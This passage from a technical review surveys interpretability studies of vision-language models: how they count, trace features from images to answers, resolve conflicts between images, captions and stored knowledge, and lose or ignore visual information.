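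Nikankin and colleagues also conclude that data processing is the main reason models are less accurate on images. The swaps alone do not establish this, because a model could process image patches and words with different components and still do equally well on both. Pixtral, for example, was better at counting from images than from lists, even though the components it used to process the two also had almost no overlap.

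### Moving later visual representations to earlier layers

More direct evidence comes from changing the visual tokens. Nikankin and colleagues first measured how similar the visual tokens were to the text tokens of the matching prompt at the same layer. The similarity rose with depth, but in their account it became high only after the model had passed the information to later positions. They therefore tried back-patching, which sends later states of the visual tokens through earlier layers again. Venhoff and colleagues used the same method for factual recall. For counting in Qwen2-VL, moving states from around layer 20 to around layer 15 worked best.

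Back-patching raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points, reportedly closing about 32% of the gap between images and text. Accuracy rose by 17.8 points for sentiment in Pixtral, which accounts for about a quarter of the average gain, but by only 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen2-VL. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of layers for each model and task and reported the best one. With only 245 images for sentiment and fewer than 400 for counting, some combinations will look good by chance. Testing the chosen layers on new images would give a fairer estimate.

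The gains could come from the extra processing rather than from closer similarity to text. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues applied back-patching to the text prompts, and the gains were smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, but accuracy on several text tasks was already 97 to 99%, which left little room for improvement. For factual recall in Qwen2-VL and Gemma-3, the control did better than back-patching the images in more than half of the settings. A delay in reaching a text-like form therefore seems to explain part of the accuracy gap on some tasks, but probably little of it for factual recall in those two models.

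### Tracing features from an image to an answer

Heads and neurons often take part in several unrelated functions, so a list of them does not show what a circuit computes. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, divided the computation of Gemma-3-4B into features that a person can try to name. They trained a transcoder for each of the 34 MLPs in its language model. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation it receives, but a transcoder receives the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

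z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), keeping only the 48 largest values

output = W₂z + b₂

Each entry in z is the strength of one feature. With the main settings, each transcoder has about 164,000 features, and at most 48 are active at any position. A separate error term holds the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder doesn't reproduce.

Yang and colleagues then computed an attribution graph for a single image and prompt. Its nodes are the input vectors, the active features, the error terms and the most likely answers. The contribution of a source s to a later target t is

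A = a_s · w

where a_s is the strength of the source and w measures how strongly the target responds to a small change in it. Suppose a feature for a hand has a strength of 4 and its link to the answer "5" has a weight of 0.5. It then adds 2 to that answer's logit. To calculate w, Yang and colleagues hold the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at their values from the original run. The rest of the network is then linear, so a target's input is the sum of the contributions from all its sources.

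The full graph is too large to read, so Yang and colleagues kept only the most influential nodes, which together accounted for 80% of the total influence, and the most influential links, which accounted for 98%. This usually left fewer than 2,000 features. They named each feature based on the inputs that activated it most, sometimes including 20 to 100 pictures chosen for the case. Human experts then grouped features with similar functions and drew the final circuit.

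One circuit explains a counting error. Given a picture of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", the model answered 5. In the graph, the image vectors activated a feature for the appearance of a hand together with the number five, which led directly to the answer "5". Yang and colleagues found no feature for six or for groups of six objects, although in another example they found one for groups of three. The logit of "6" was no higher than those of unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The model seems to have relied on what hands usually look like instead of counting.

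The researchers suspect that the vision encoder did not represent the sixth finger well enough, but they acknowledge that the language model may have ignored it. A missing feature does not show which explanation is correct, because the transcoder may have failed to capture it or pruning may have removed it. Training a probe to distinguish five from six fingers in the visual tokens would help, since in some other cases a model represents the correct count but does not output it.

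Yang and colleagues tested their circuits by changing features during a run. Steering sets a feature to a chosen strength v and adds the difference to the residual stream:

h ← h + (v − z)d

where z is the feature's original strength and d is the direction it writes. In circuit patching, they change a group of features together. With a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet", they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those they had found for Earth. Later features and the answer changed to Earth. This is good evidence that these features can control the answer, but it does not validate the circuit for the six-fingered hand. Suppressing the hand feature and checking whether "5" becomes less likely would be a start.

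### What the traces leave out

The steering and patching experiments run on a version of the model in which transcoders replace the MLPs, so their results may not hold exactly in the original. The error terms measure how much of the computation the features miss, but don't show what the missing part does. The method also fixes the attention patterns, so if the model gave the wrong answer because it attended too little to the sixth finger, the graph would show the effect of that low attention but not its cause.

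The final circuits also depend on which features the experts selected and how they named them. Yang and colleagues judged the interventions by inspecting examples and did not measure their success rate. They studied a single 4-billion-parameter model whose visual tokens, unlike LLaVA's, can all attend to one another in the language model. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also traces words in captions back to small image regions.

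The traces offer only indirect evidence on whether images and text share circuits because Yang and colleagues did not trace the same task in text. They report that features combining visual and verbal meaning, such as one for both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance, appear mainly from about layer 20. In earlier layers, most features are specific to either images or text. Their account of visual addition is less clear because they say in the main text that the model computes sums such as 1 + 2 partly with visual features, but suggest in the appendix that more abstract features for mathematical operations compute them. They also note that it is difficult to distinguish features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result.

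### A common space for meaning

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a model's middle layers represent inputs with similar meanings in similar ways, whether these are images, sounds, code or sentences in different languages. This may seem to contradict the idea that images and text are processed by separate circuits. The name comes from a theory that a region of the human brain combines information from different senses. If a model's training data is mostly English, they expect English words to be useful for interpreting these shared representations.

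Wu and colleagues tested LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B on 1,000 COCO photographs with captions. The activations for a photograph were more similar to those for its own caption than to those for other captions. The difference need not be large, since similarities of 0.30 with the right caption and 0.25 with the others would fit this result. They also gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images and applied the logit lens. In some middle layers, the correct colour was the closest word in the whole vocabulary for just over 20% of patches, which is far above chance but still a minority.

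Wu and colleagues ran a causal test on Chameleon using images with two colours. They took the output direction for the word naming a new colour, subtracted the direction for the word naming one of the original colours, and replaced the activations of all patches of that original colour with the result. They then asked the model which two colours the image contained. An answer counted as correct only if it named both the new colour and the unchanged one, so making the model more likely to say the new colour everywhere would not be enough. At the best layer, this worked in more than 80% of 48 cases. Later layers can therefore use a vector derived from words as if it described part of an image. However, the test is small and covers only four basic colours.

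This does not conflict with the findings of Nikankin and colleagues, because different components can produce similar activations. One set of heads could count dots and another could count words, and both could add a similar vector for "three" to the residual stream. Later components could then use either vector in the same way. The successful swaps of query and generation parts fit this account.

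The evidence counts against a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which a model converts images into the common space early and then processes them with the same components as text. The query parts of the circuits overlapped little, even though the question was almost identical in both formats. It is less certain that images reach the common space late. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens entering the first layer already resemble text vectors from the middle of the network. Nikankin and colleagues compared vectors within the same layer, which would miss this resemblance, so their measurement may make visual tokens look less text-like in the early layers than they are.

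*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) compares the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a related text model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It reports that the two have 4,703 important neurons in common, or 74.5% of all those identified in either. Because the comparison is between two models, it does not show whether one model uses the same neurons for images and text.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared how models make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages and found partly shared circuits. The circuits overlapped more when the languages required the same grammatical operation. Similarly, images and text may share more circuitry where both require the same step, such as choosing the final number.

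Developers need to know whether an improvement in one format carries over to the other. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) finds that, in text models, circuits shared between sums in digits and sums in words help predict whether a model can handle both. Che and colleagues improved counting in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by fine-tuning it on 8,000 simple synthetic images, which raised its average accuracy on two other image sets by 8.4 points. Testing that model on typed lists would show whether it had learned to count better in general or only to extract numbers from pictures.

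## How models choose between the image, the text and stored knowledge

Image and text versions of the same task have the same answer, but in practice a photograph and its caption may conflict. An online shop might show a blue jacket above the words "red jacket", so the input contains both answers and the model has to choose one. The blue strawberry is a different kind of conflict, because the answer "red" isn't in the prompt and can come only from stored knowledge.

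Whether a model should rely on the image or on stored knowledge depends on the question. If a picture shows a blue strawberry, "blue" is the right answer to "What colour is this strawberry?" but the wrong answer to "What colour are strawberries usually?" Some studies report that models rely too much on the image and others that they rely on it too little, but they often test models with different questions.

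### When the caption contradicts the image

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired photographs from five collections with wrong captions, such as "A photo of a cat" for a dog. They picked each wrong label at random from the other labels in the same collection. They then asked four 7-billion-parameter models either what the image showed or what the caption said, and compared the results with the models' accuracy when given only the image or only the caption.

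Almost every model lost accuracy when the two disagreed, mostly because it gave the answer from the wrong source. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more when the question was about the caption, so they favoured the image. LLaVA-1.5 tended to follow the caption on two of the collections, even when the question was about the image. In Qwen2.5-VL, the result depended heavily on the photographs:

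| Photographs | Correct when asked about the image | Correct when asked about the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 91.7% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet100 | 88.3% | 86.6% |
| CUB-Color (colours of birds) | 59.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.5% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.4% | 98.4% |

CIFAR photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so their content is harder to recognise than a word in a caption. This may be why Qwen2.5-VL followed the caption on CIFAR but not on Pascal VOC.

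Linear probes on Pascal VOC could recover both the image's label and the caption's after the early layers, and by the last layers could also detect whether the two matched, so the models had the information they needed. Hua and colleagues then grouped the activations into clusters and measured whether the clusters corresponded more closely to the image labels or the caption labels. The more closely they corresponded to the labels of the source the question was about, the more accurate the model was, with a correlation of 0.94. But this figure comes from the last layer, where activations should already reflect the answer the model is about to give, so it is weak evidence of how the model chose.

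To look for components that affect the choice, Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of single attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL at the final token. Some heads, which they call router heads, favoured whichever source the question asked about. Promotion heads favoured one source regardless of the question. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they multiplied the output of one head of each type by ten:

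| Head | Pascal VOC, image question | Pascal VOC, caption question | CIFAR-10, image question | CIFAR-10, caption question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | +3.5 | +6.3 | +9.9 | −0.2 |
| Image promotion | +4.6 | −31.0 | +12.9 | −7.7 |
| Caption promotion | −18.3 | +10.3 | −9.7 | +1.0 |

Hua and colleagues found these heads using Pascal VOC, and the effects mostly carried over to the other datasets. One exception was CUB-Color, where the router head lowered accuracy on caption questions by 4.9 points. Multiplying a head's output by ten takes it far outside its normal range, so the results show how these heads can affect an answer, but not how much they normally do.

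*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more general reliance on text, which it calls "blind faith in text". When the text was relevant but disagreed with the image, the models usually followed the text in more than half of cases, and open models did so more than proprietary ones. Claude Sonnet was the least affected by misleading text, and Qwen2-VL-7B followed wrong text in only 29% of cases. The questions were about the image, so the test could not detect whether models also wrongly follow the image when asked about the caption, as Hua and colleagues found with InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision.

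### How uncertainty affects the choice

A model might follow the caption because it generally favours text, or because the image is hard to interpret. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, separated these explanations by varying the difficulty of the image and the text independently. An easy image showed one red square, while in harder ones the square was smaller, partly covered or accompanied by other shapes. An easy text said that the square was blue, and a harder one said that it was the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings, so the model also had to recall that colour.

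They gave each model the image alone and the text alone, and measured its uncertainty in each case by the entropy of its answer:

H = −Σ p log p

Here, p is the probability of each possible next word, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and "orange" 0.1, the entropy is about 0.33. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.06. The relative uncertainty is

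ΔH = 2(H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

If the image gives an entropy of 0.33 and the text 0.06, ΔH is about −1.4. Negative values mean the model is more certain when it has only the text.

In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as ΔH rose. The models differed in their balance point, the value of ΔH at which they followed each source half the time. It was near or above zero in the LLaVA models but below zero in the Qwen models, which tended to follow the image even when the text was somewhat easier. Given the same conflicting image and text, a Qwen model can therefore follow the image while a LLaVA model follows the text.

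Simple counts of how often a model follows the image can therefore mislead. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but according to Zhang and colleagues this was because it was more certain about the image than the text in more cases. When uncertainty was equal, Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images. This is consistent with its reliance on captions for CIFAR if it was much less certain about the tiny photographs.

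One weakness of the measure is that entropies of 0.001 and 0.003 give the same ΔH as 0.2 and 0.6, although in the first case the model is almost certain of both answers. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed cases with high and low total entropy separately, so this weakness probably does not explain the main result.

They also used the logit lens to track the leading answer through the layers. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it switched between the image's answer and the text's answer an average of 1.43 times near the balance point, compared with 0.71 times when one source was clearly easier. They interpret this as hesitation. A simpler explanation is that the two answers have nearly equal logits, so small changes from layer to layer can reverse their order.

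### Heads that favour the image over stored knowledge

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used pictures of implausible scenes to study conflicts between images and stored knowledge. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to continue the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" reached 26%.

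Ortu and colleagues kept 436 examples for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma-3-12B, leaving out cases in which the image-based word was already more likely than the knowledge-based word without the image. With the image present, the knowledge-based word was more likely in 27% and 24% of cases, respectively. Favouring that word is not necessarily a mistake, because the prompt does not say whether the sentence should describe the picture or the world in general. The comparison slightly favours the image, because the researchers chose the image-based word to which the model gave the highest probability with the picture present, but chose the knowledge-based word from a run without it.

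Applying the logit lens to each attention head's output at the final token identified the 20 heads that most favoured the image's answer and the 20 that most favoured the answer from stored knowledge. Most were in the last layers. The heads favouring the image's answer directed about 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for those favouring stored knowledge and 22% for the average head. MLPs more often favoured stored knowledge.

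To test cause and effect, Ortu and colleagues changed the attention weights at the final token:

image weights of the image-favouring heads × (1 − λ)

text weights of the knowledge-favouring heads × (1 + λ)

Setting λ to 0.5, for example, halves the first group's attention to the image and raises the second group's attention to the text by half. Raising λ increased the share of knowledge-based answers to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and 83% in Gemma-3. Negative values lowered the share to 16% in LLaVA-NeXT. Applying the same change to 100 random heads had little effect.

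The image-favouring heads also attended to the part of the picture that caused the conflict. Ortu and colleagues found that setting just 10 to 30% of the most-attended visual tokens to zero made LLaVA-NeXT return to the knowledge-based answer much more often, while zeroing random tokens did not. They also outlined the unusual object in 20 pictures and compared attention inside and outside the outline. In Gemma-3, the median ratio of inside to outside attention was 4.41 for the image-favouring heads and 0.92 for random heads. The sample is small and the ratio varied widely, with the middle half of the pictures between 1.09 and 7.85, so the heads are a useful but unreliable way to locate the object.

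Reducing these heads' attention to the image did not affect accuracy on POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about whether objects are present. Ortu and colleagues therefore argue that the model uses these heads specifically to resolve conflicts. But other heads may have taken over, and answering yes-or-no questions may not require the heads that help to name an object.

### Asking what colour a strawberry usually is

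In the blue strawberry experiments, Lietzow and colleagues asked what colour an object is "here" or "usually", to make clear whether the model should answer from the image or from stored knowledge. They used a set of 469 recoloured images of everyday objects, excluding two whose original and new colours overlapped.

The five models answered the question about the picture correctly at least 86% of the time, even with the recoloured images. They did much worse on the question about the usual colour when the image contradicted the answer. Accuracy was then 17.7% for Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 21.7% for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, 32.4% for PaliGemma 3B, 44.6% for PaliGemma 10B and 55.7% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

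With the original images, the models answered the same question correctly 92 to 96% of the time. A picture of a red strawberry also supplies the answer, so this does not prove that the models knew all the usual colours. Some of the errors with recoloured images may therefore come from missing knowledge, although this is unlikely for an object as familiar as a strawberry. Asking the question without an image would help to identify those errors.

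For the internal analysis, Lietzow and colleagues kept only examples in which the model answered both questions about the recoloured image correctly. This left 73 to 212 examples per model, or 16 to 45% of the total. The results therefore show how a model gives the knowledge-based answer when it succeeds, but they may not explain why it sometimes wrongly answers "blue" when asked about the usual colour.

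### Patching in both directions

Lietzow and colleagues patched activations at the final token in both directions. Copying them from the "here" run into the "usually" run could change the answer from "red" to "blue", and copying them the other way could change it from "blue" to "red".

The decision window is the smallest set of consecutive layers that accounts for at least 80% of the total rise in the restoration score. It began at 52 to 76% of the model's depth and spanned 7 to 16 layers. Activations from the two runs took effect at different layers. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, those from the "here" run changed at least half the answers from layer 18, and those from the "usually" run did so from layer 21. In LLaVA-NeXT, the layers were 12 for "here" and 31 for "usually".

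Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models use the image by default and need additional processing to answer from stored knowledge. But the delay could reflect how long the image continues to influence the final token, rather than when the model recalls the usual colour. After a patch at layer 12, later layers can still draw on the question and the image through attention. In the "here" run, they could keep adding "blue" to the final token and overwrite the patched information.

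They next patched each attention head separately. They called a head promoting if patching it strongly moved the answer towards the source run's answer, and suppressing if patching it moved the answer away from it. Together, these heads made up 2.5 to 4.8% of all heads, mostly in the second half of the network, and promoting heads alone made up 1.6 to 3.8%.

Copying a single promoting head's output from the "here" run changed between 26.9% and 74.0% of the knowledge-based answers, but copying it from the "usually" run changed at most 2.6% of the image-based ones. The 2.6% figure suggests that these heads are not sufficient to restore knowledge-based answers, at least individually, although the paper describes them as sufficient.

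### Removing the heads

Setting the outputs of all promoting heads to zero at the final token switched 68 to 96% of the knowledge-based answers to the colour shown in the image, but changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of the image-based answers. Without these heads, the models usually named the colour in the image whichever question they were asked.

The difference could partly reflect how large a lead each answer had initially. Suppose "red" leads by 1 logit when the question is about the usual colour, while "blue" leads by 6 when it is about the picture. Damage that lowers the leading answer's logit by 2 would then change only "red". General damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because removing the suppressing heads changed at most 19.2% of the knowledge-based answers. But there were fewer suppressing heads, so removing equal numbers of random heads would be a better control.

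A larger problem is that Lietzow and colleagues chose the heads by comparing the two questions. This should find heads that respond to the word "usually". Removing them might prevent the model from following the instruction, and the image's colour would then be its answer to a general question about colour. To check this, they repeated the selection using the same question with the original and recoloured images. The table gives the share of answers that changed when they removed the promoting heads from each selection:

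| Model | Heads found by changing the question: knowledge-based answers | Same heads: image-based answers | Heads found by changing the image: knowledge-based answers | Same heads: image-based answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
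| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

Lietzow and colleagues argue that both tests support the same conclusion, because even 40.6% is well below 68%. However, in the Qwen and LLaVA models, the second selection changed many more image-based answers than knowledge-based ones, the opposite of the first, so image-based answers also depend on particular heads. There is strong evidence that answering from knowledge relies on a small set of heads, but it is less certain that answering from the image is the default. Lietzow and colleagues suggest testing each question with each image, to find heads that matter more in a conflict than expected from the separate effects of question and image.

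The results extend beyond colour. The researchers repeated the analysis on unusual scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, with 17 to 33 usable examples per model. In every model, the new selection of heads included most of the original promoting heads. Removing the new selection changed 38 to 59% of the knowledge-based answers and 4 to 14% of the image-based ones, a difference that was statistically significant in four of the five models.

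### Routing heads and writing heads

Lietzow and colleagues divide the important heads by what they add to the final token. Writing heads add the answer in a form that the logit lens can decode. To find these, the researchers subtracted each head's output in the "usually" run from its output in the "here" run and decoded the difference. For a few late heads, the image's colour was among the top 20 decoded words in more than 80% of examples.

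Most of the other heads almost never produced a readable colour, but removing them as a group changed the answer. Lietzow and colleagues call these routing heads and conclude that they control which information reaches the writing heads. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the important heads directed 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention to the image for the "here" question than for the "usually" question. In PaliGemma, attention to the image was high for both questions and hardly changed, so the heads must have taken different information from the same positions.

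Hua and colleagues use "routing" differently. Their router heads favour the source that the question asks about, whether or not those heads also write the answer. The evidence for the proposed routing heads here is weaker than the evidence for the writing heads, because the logit lens can miss a colour that a head carries. A direct test of the sequence would be to remove the proposed routing heads and check whether the writing heads then produce a different colour.

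The models also differ in how much they depend on any one head. In PaliGemma 3B, removing a single head changed 58.7% of the knowledge-based answers. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, removing any single head that Lietzow and colleagues report changed at most 9.4%, but removing all 21 promoting heads changed 68.4%. Removing MLPs usually had a smaller effect than removing the promoting heads. The researchers take this to mean that MLPs strengthen the knowledge-based answer after the heads have selected it.

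### When stored knowledge prevails

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, examined the opposite mistake, where a model relies on stored knowledge and answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a blue banana. They tested ten models on a larger version of the recoloured dataset. In the last layer, the image's colour had a higher logit than the usual colour in most of the 493 examples, from 58% to 96% depending on the model. The share rose from 58% in the smaller InternVL2 model to 87% in the larger one, and from 75% to 96% in Qwen2-VL, but was 91% for both sizes of LLaVA-1.5.

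Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also patched activations from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. Replacing the activations at all positions changed 60 to 84% of answers from the image's colour to the usual one. Replacing only the final token's activations changed at most 1% of them. Lietzow and colleagues found strong effects at the final token, but they changed the question instead of the image. Information about which question was asked can be present at the final token alone, while the model can still draw on the visual tokens for information about the image.

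The cases in which the unmodified model preferred the usual colour are better evidence for the influence of stored knowledge than the patching result. Patching copies in activations from an image of a yellow banana, which give the model visual evidence for "yellow". The model could be following that inserted evidence, so the result does not show that stored knowledge overrode the original image.

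Visual illusions give a clearer example of answers that do not change with the image. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. A model may have learned from its training data that the right answer is "the same". In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 27 classic illusions so that the right answer reversed, for example by making the two circles different sizes. They also made versions of each picture without the misleading surroundings.

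They tested 15 models, all released by 2025, and asked each question in two opposite forms, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" A response counted as correct only if both answers were right:

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original without misleading cues | Altered without misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
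| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87 points on the illusions and 44 points without the misleading cues. Sun and colleagues call the ratio of these drops, 1.97, the illusion multiplier, and they take values above 1 as a sign that memory overrides the image. This is plausible for GPT-5, which repeated the textbook answer even though it could often detect the change in the simpler pictures. However, the 44-point drop shows that it found some changes hard to detect even without an illusion.

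The multiplier is less useful for weak models. Qwen2.5-VL 3B's multiplier was only 0.13, but its accuracy on the original illusions was already so low that it could not drop much further. It was also poor at detecting the changes when there were no misleading cues, so its errors probably came more from visual processing than from memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the altered illusions than on the originals, so the textbook answer does not dominate in every model.

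Sun and colleagues also instructed the models to "ignore prior knowledge" and compare carefully. On size illusions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy by 64 points on the altered pictures but lowered it by 84 points on the originals. They conclude that the instruction makes GPT-5 switch from recalling the answer to using the image, but GPT-5 could have got much the same result by switching its answer from "the same" to "different" for most pictures, without perceiving them any better. Qwen2.5-VL 3B improved by 13 points on the altered pictures and 26 on the originals, which a change of preferred answer alone would not explain.

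Models can also fail at visual comparisons that give them no familiar answer to recall. In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng (2025) asked models whether two pictures showed the same object, made of simple shapes, after it had been moved, rotated or resized as a whole. No model did significantly better than chance, while the human evaluator got every example right. If a model gives the same answer after an illusion is altered, that is therefore weak evidence that it is answering from memory, unless it can detect the same change in a simpler picture.

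### The question and the difficulty of the image

The results differ less than the general claims about them suggest:

| Conflict | What the prompt asks for | Difficulty of the visual judgement | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong caption, Pascal VOC (Qwen2.5-VL) | What the image shows | Low | Image |
| Wrong caption, CIFAR (Qwen2.5-VL) | What the image shows | High | Caption |
| Recoloured object | The colour in the picture | Low | Image |
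| Recoloured object | The usual colour | Low | Image in four of five models |
| Implausible scene | A continuation of a sentence | Mostly low | Image |
| Altered illusion (GPT-5) | What the image shows | High | Familiar answer |

Models mostly answer questions about an image from the image itself when the relevant detail is easy to recognise. Captions and familiar answers have more influence when the detail is small or requires a precise comparison. The vision encoder's bias towards large, central objects may add to this by weakening the evidence for other objects before it reaches the language model.

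When a question asks for an object's usual colour rather than the colour shown, the image is easy to interpret, so visual difficulty cannot explain the errors. The model has to keep the image's colour from determining the answer, and experiments by Lietzow and colleagues suggest that this depends on relatively few attention heads. An explicit instruction helps, but even with the word "usually" in the question, only Qwen2.5-VL 7B was right more than half the time.

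Zhang and colleagues tested the role of uncertainty only in conflicts between images and supplied text, but it may also affect conflicts between images and stored knowledge. If so, a model should be more likely to answer "blue" if it is unsure what colour the object usually has, and more likely to answer "red" if the picture is blurred. To test this, researchers could measure the model's uncertainty about the usual colour without an image, blur the recoloured object by different amounts, and ask both questions each time. If uncertainty governs the choice, both kinds of error should change gradually with it. If the model mainly fails to follow the word "usually", it should make many errors even for objects whose usual colour it is nearly certain of.

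Developers would also need to vary image quality when testing how their models handle conflicts. Qwen2.5-VL appears to select the requested source quite reliably on clear photographs from Pascal VOC, but with CIFAR-100's tiny images it correctly reported what the image showed less than a third of the time.

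## Visual information that is present but not used

A model can give a wrong answer about a picture even when no caption or familiar answer competes with the image. Either the encoder or connector lost the necessary information, or the information reached the language model but did not affect the answer.

### Locating the failure

To find where a failure begins, researchers take questions that the model gets wrong and try to recover the right answer from its activations at successive stages, from the encoder's output to the final token. If they can recover it at one stage but not the next, the information probably disappeared or became harder to read between the two. If they can still recover it from the final token in the last layer, the problem probably lies in turning that activation into words.

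A trained probe may also extract information that the model itself cannot use. If all the objects in a set of test pictures are the same size, a probe could predict the number of objects from the total coloured area, even if the activations represent only the area. The probe would learn the link between area and number from labelled examples that the model never had, so its success would not show that the model had counted the objects.

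*RepProbe* (2026), a test of how well video models count repeated actions, uses a stricter version of the method. It trains a linear probe on the last layer's activation at the last prompt token, the vector from which the model predicts the start of its answer. The probe is no more powerful than the model's output matrix W, which is also linear. Yet the probe recovered counts from 1 to 20 far more accurately than the models reported them, so a different W could have produced better answers from the same vector. But the probe had 1,000 labelled clips for a single task, whereas W has to work for every word in every context.

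### Comparing encoders with full models

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) avoided trained probes for most of their tests in *Hidden in plain sight*. They used four vision encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each encoder was already connected to the language model Vicuna v1.5 in a vision-language model. The developers of these models had trained only the connector, so each encoder was the same inside the model as outside it.

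In three of the six tasks, the model must match a point marked in one picture to one of four points, labelled A to D, in another. In semantic correspondence, the correct point is on the same part of a similar object, such as the left leg of another animal. In object affordance, it is on a part with the same function, such as a handle, and in low-level matching, it is the same spot in a scene after a change of light or viewpoint. Fu and colleagues read an answer directly from the encoder by choosing the option whose patch vector had the highest cosine similarity with that of the marked point.

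They used similar comparisons for two other tasks, finding the picture that shows a different object (3D object awareness) and finding the picture that matches another in art style. Only depth estimation, which asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, required training a small network on the encoder's output. The table shows the results for two of the encoders:

| Task | Chance | DINOv2, encoder alone | DINOv2, full model | CLIP, encoder alone | CLIP, full model |
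|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 38.4% | 29.7% |
| Low-level matching | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 53.2% | 18.1% |
| Object affordance | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 29.5% | 17.1% |
| 3D object awareness | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 50.3% | 32.8% |
| Art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 76.1% | 53.8% |
| Depth estimation | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 85.2% | 62.3% |

Most of the full models' scores were close to or below chance. They could fall below chance because the models favoured certain answer letters, whatever the picture showed. Even the depth scores overstate how much the models used the image, since the models still got 59 to 62% right with a blank picture.

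DINOv2 gave the best direct readout in five of the six tasks, but the full model built on it did not come first in any. Judging encoders by the full model's answers can therefore hide which one supplies the best visual information. Fu and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

They then applied the same comparisons to the visual tokens after the connector and in every layer of the language model, for the three matching tasks and art style. Accuracy mostly did not drop. With DINOv2, it fell sharply in the last layer for object affordance and art style, but this drop cannot explain the wrong answers because they do not depend on the visual tokens' last-layer output.

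The direct readout has an easier task than the model. Fu and colleagues give it the locations of the marked points, whereas the model has to find small dots and letters in the pictures and work out that it should compare them. If the model confuses points B and C, this counts as a failure to use visual information even if it compared the points correctly.

The models might also have misunderstood the question. To test this, Fu and colleagues placed 1, 5 or 10 trainable vectors before the prompt and trained them on 1,000 examples of the task, leaving the model unchanged. Accuracy rose only slightly, and using ten vectors instead of five added little.

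Finally, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately. Fine-tuning the language model gave the highest accuracy on most tasks. According to the project page for *Hidden in plain sight*, it also did the most to reduce the preference for certain letters and to improve attention to the images. They conclude that the language model is the main bottleneck.

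This is probably right for the models they tested, but the language models in the four main systems had stayed frozen during multimodal training, so they had more to learn than the language model in a typical product. Fine-tuning also teaches a new skill, and the component that learns it best may not be the one that caused the original errors. *DepthLM* provides some separate support, reporting that vision-language models can match specialised vision models at estimating depth after fine-tuning on text answers, with no change to their architecture.

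### What the image values contain

An attention head computes three vectors at each position, called the query, the key and the value. (The query vector exists at every position and is unrelated to the term "query token".) The weight that position i gives to position j is

weight(i, j) = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)

where qᵢ is the query at position i, kⱼ is the key at position j and d is their length. The head then adds up the values vⱼ, multiplied by these weights. The key of a visual token thus affects how much attention the token receives, and its value determines what it passes on. If the image comes before the question, neither depends on the question.

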